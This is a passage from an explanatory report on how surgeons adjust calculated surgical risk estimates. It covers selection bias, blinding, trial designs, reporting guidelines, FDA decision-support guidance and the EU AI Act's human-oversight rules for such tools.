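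Suppose that surgeons raise the risk estimates of 1,000 patients in clinic, and that 96 of them would die if all had the operation. The surgeons advise against it for the 300 at greatest risk, who have a 20% chance of death and would have accounted for 60 of the deaths. The other 700 go ahead and 36 die, a rate of 5.1%. This is just below the break-even rate, although the surgeons' estimates were right on average for all 1,000 patients.

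The two distortions add up. If extra care then prevents a quarter of those 36 deaths, 27 of the 700 patients die, or 3.9%. The regression would give a γ of about 0.55, assuming the model is right about everyone else. In the earlier example, γ was 0.52 for surgeons who really had raised the estimates too far. We could hardly distinguish the two groups of surgeons with an accuracy study, even with a very large sample.

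Researchers can at least show how much the missing patients might matter. If the 300 had been at the same risk as the 700, the overall death rate would have been 5.1%, and if their risk had been 30%, it would have been 12.6%. Researchers can calculate these limits only if staff record the estimates at the first consultation, before anyone decides whether to operate, because a study that starts in the operating theatre will miss patients who don't have surgery.

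The model has the same gap because developers fit surgical models to people who had operations. The records include frail patients whom surgeons thought fit enough for surgery, but not other frail patients. A model that is well calibrated for patients who have surgery may therefore underestimate the risk for those being considered for it in clinic. A surgeon who raises an estimate in clinic may partly be correcting for this.

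### Blinding, outside judges and silent running

If surgeons give their own estimates before seeing the model's, the model's estimates can't influence theirs. Wong and colleagues didn't blind the teams in SNAP-2 to risk tools, but they did check the 4,751 patients whose teams had also used one. Those teams' estimates had an AUROC of 0.88, almost the same as for teams that relied on judgement alone. This is mildly reassuring, but the two groups had different patients, and the teams chose from six risk ranges, so an estimate could change a lot and still fall in the same range.

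Blinding does not remove the effects of extra care or selection, because a worried surgeon will act on the worry with or without a calculator. It may also change how often surgeons adjust the estimate. A surgeon who has just written down a risk of 14% may be more willing to adjust the calculator's 7% than one who sees the 7% first. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the surgeons to record their own estimate first and comparing how often each half adjusts.

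Wong and colleagues suggest using judges from outside the care team. This would stop the study from prompting extra care, but it wouldn't remove the extra care that the treating team gives anyway. Suppose an outside surgeon examines the frail 82-year-old and correctly puts her risk at 14%. Her own team notices the same frailty and books a critical care bed, which halves the risk to 7%. The outside surgeon's estimate then looks twice as high as it should be, and her own surgeon's would too.

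Another option is silent running, in which the software calculates and stores estimates that nobody sees. The hospital can then check whether the model is well calibrated for its own patients, without affecting their care, before showing estimates to surgeons. But surgeons can't override an estimate they haven't seen, so to test overrides silently, the hospital would have to ask surgeons outside the care team to adjust the estimates, and keep the results from the treating team until the outcomes are known. This would test whether surgeons can adjust accurately, but not what they do when the patient is their own and the estimate can affect care.

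### What a randomised trial can answer

Accuracy studies show which risk estimate was closest to what happened, but not what would have happened if the surgeon had seen a different estimate or had been unable to change it. To find that out, researchers have to assign the tool at random, and they can randomise different parts of it.

| What they randomise | What stays the same | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
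| Whether surgeons see the estimate | Surgeons decide as they wish | Whether seeing it changes decisions and outcomes |
| Whether surgeons can override the estimate | All surgeons see it | Whether the override feature changes how often they use the tool, what they decide and how patients fare |
| Whether the hospital receives the adjusted figure | All surgeons see the estimate and choose a setting | Whether acting on the adjustment helps the patients who get one |

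The second design directly tests a feature like the SAS. A trial that compares hospital units that have the whole tool with units that don't can't separate an override's effect from the model's. The trial of the CONCERN warning system made this kind of comparison.

The third design comes closest to measuring the effect of extra care. Surgeons in both groups identify patients they consider riskier than the model does, so researchers can compare similar patients. If 9.6% of these patients die when the figure stays sealed and 7.2% die when the hospital receives it, passing it on prevents a quarter of these deaths. The sealed group also gives a cleaner test of the surgeons' accuracy, though an imperfect one, because a trial can't ethically stop surgeons from booking a bed for a patient they are worried about.

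Trials can also deal with selection if researchers randomise patients in clinic and follow all of them, including those who never have surgery. Researchers could compare one-year survival between the groups, whatever treatment each patient had. They should also count harm to other patients, such as those whose operations the hospital cancels because raised estimates have filled the critical care beds.

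The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. Detecting a difference between rates of 9.6% and 7.2% takes about 2,100 adjusted patients in each group, or 84,000 operations in total if surgeons adjust one estimate in twenty. Researchers would probably also have to randomise surgeons or whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because a surgeon who uses the override for one patient may think differently about the next. Randomising this way raises the number further. A feasible trial would more likely measure whether decisions change, how often hospitals cancel operations, or how well patients understand their risk.

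A trial can give a favourable result even if the estimates are poor. Patients with a real risk of 3% might benefit from a bed they were given because their risk was estimated at 9.6%. The hospital would have found a useful way to allocate beds, but surgeons would still be telling patients a figure about three times the real risk. A trial could also find that an accurate adjustment changes nothing, since surgeons who saw the NSQIP estimates in the experiment by Sacks and colleagues were no more or less willing to operate than those who did not. Wong and colleagues suggest that researchers should now test whether decisions based on the combined SORT model improve outcomes, rather than continue to compare predictions.

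### What researchers should report

Three reporting guidelines cover different stages of this work. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is for studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers should state whether users have to handle the input data or interact with the model, and how much expertise they need. If a predictor depends on judgement, as ASA class does, researchers should also describe the people who made it. Neither item is about overrides, so a study of the NSQIP calculator could follow the guideline while leaving every patient at SAS 1.

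DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early studies of AI tools in live clinical use, comes closest to covering overrides. Under it, researchers should report how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds. They can report a change of mind only if they recorded the user's judgement before the user saw the recommendation.

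Under CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI, researchers should explain what part people played in handling the input data, what output the system produced and how that output contributed to decisions. They should also describe any analysis of the system's errors. A trial report could include all of this and still omit the death rate among patients whose estimates clinicians changed, so anyone testing an override should add it.

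### What regulators require

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

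Software that gives one specific output normally fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning and for discussion with the patient. The NSQIP calculator and SORT aren't in the guidance, but their use before planned surgery looks similar. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate escalation of care, remains under FDA oversight. The FDA reasons that clinicians in a hurry have too little time to weigh other information and are more likely to over-rely on the software.

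To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the algorithm's inputs, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that missing or unexpected values be flagged in the output. A surgeon who knows which inputs the model uses is less likely to count them again in an adjustment. But these recommendations concern the algorithm's performance, and developers don't have to show that clinicians' changes improve on it.

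The European Union's AI Act deals with overrides more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes the requirement that the person overseeing a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. If a surgeon can already ignore a calculator's figure, Article 14 doesn't seem to require an adjustment button. It also doesn't require evidence that a clinician's override makes the estimate more accurate.

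These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices. The National Law Review includes law enforcement among the listed fields, so the earlier date may apply to some tools that assess offenders. The later date would apply to a surgical risk calculator only if it counts as both an AI system and a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

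Article 14 may also apply only in part to medical devices. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where the law on a product already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Systems on the market before the rules start need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.
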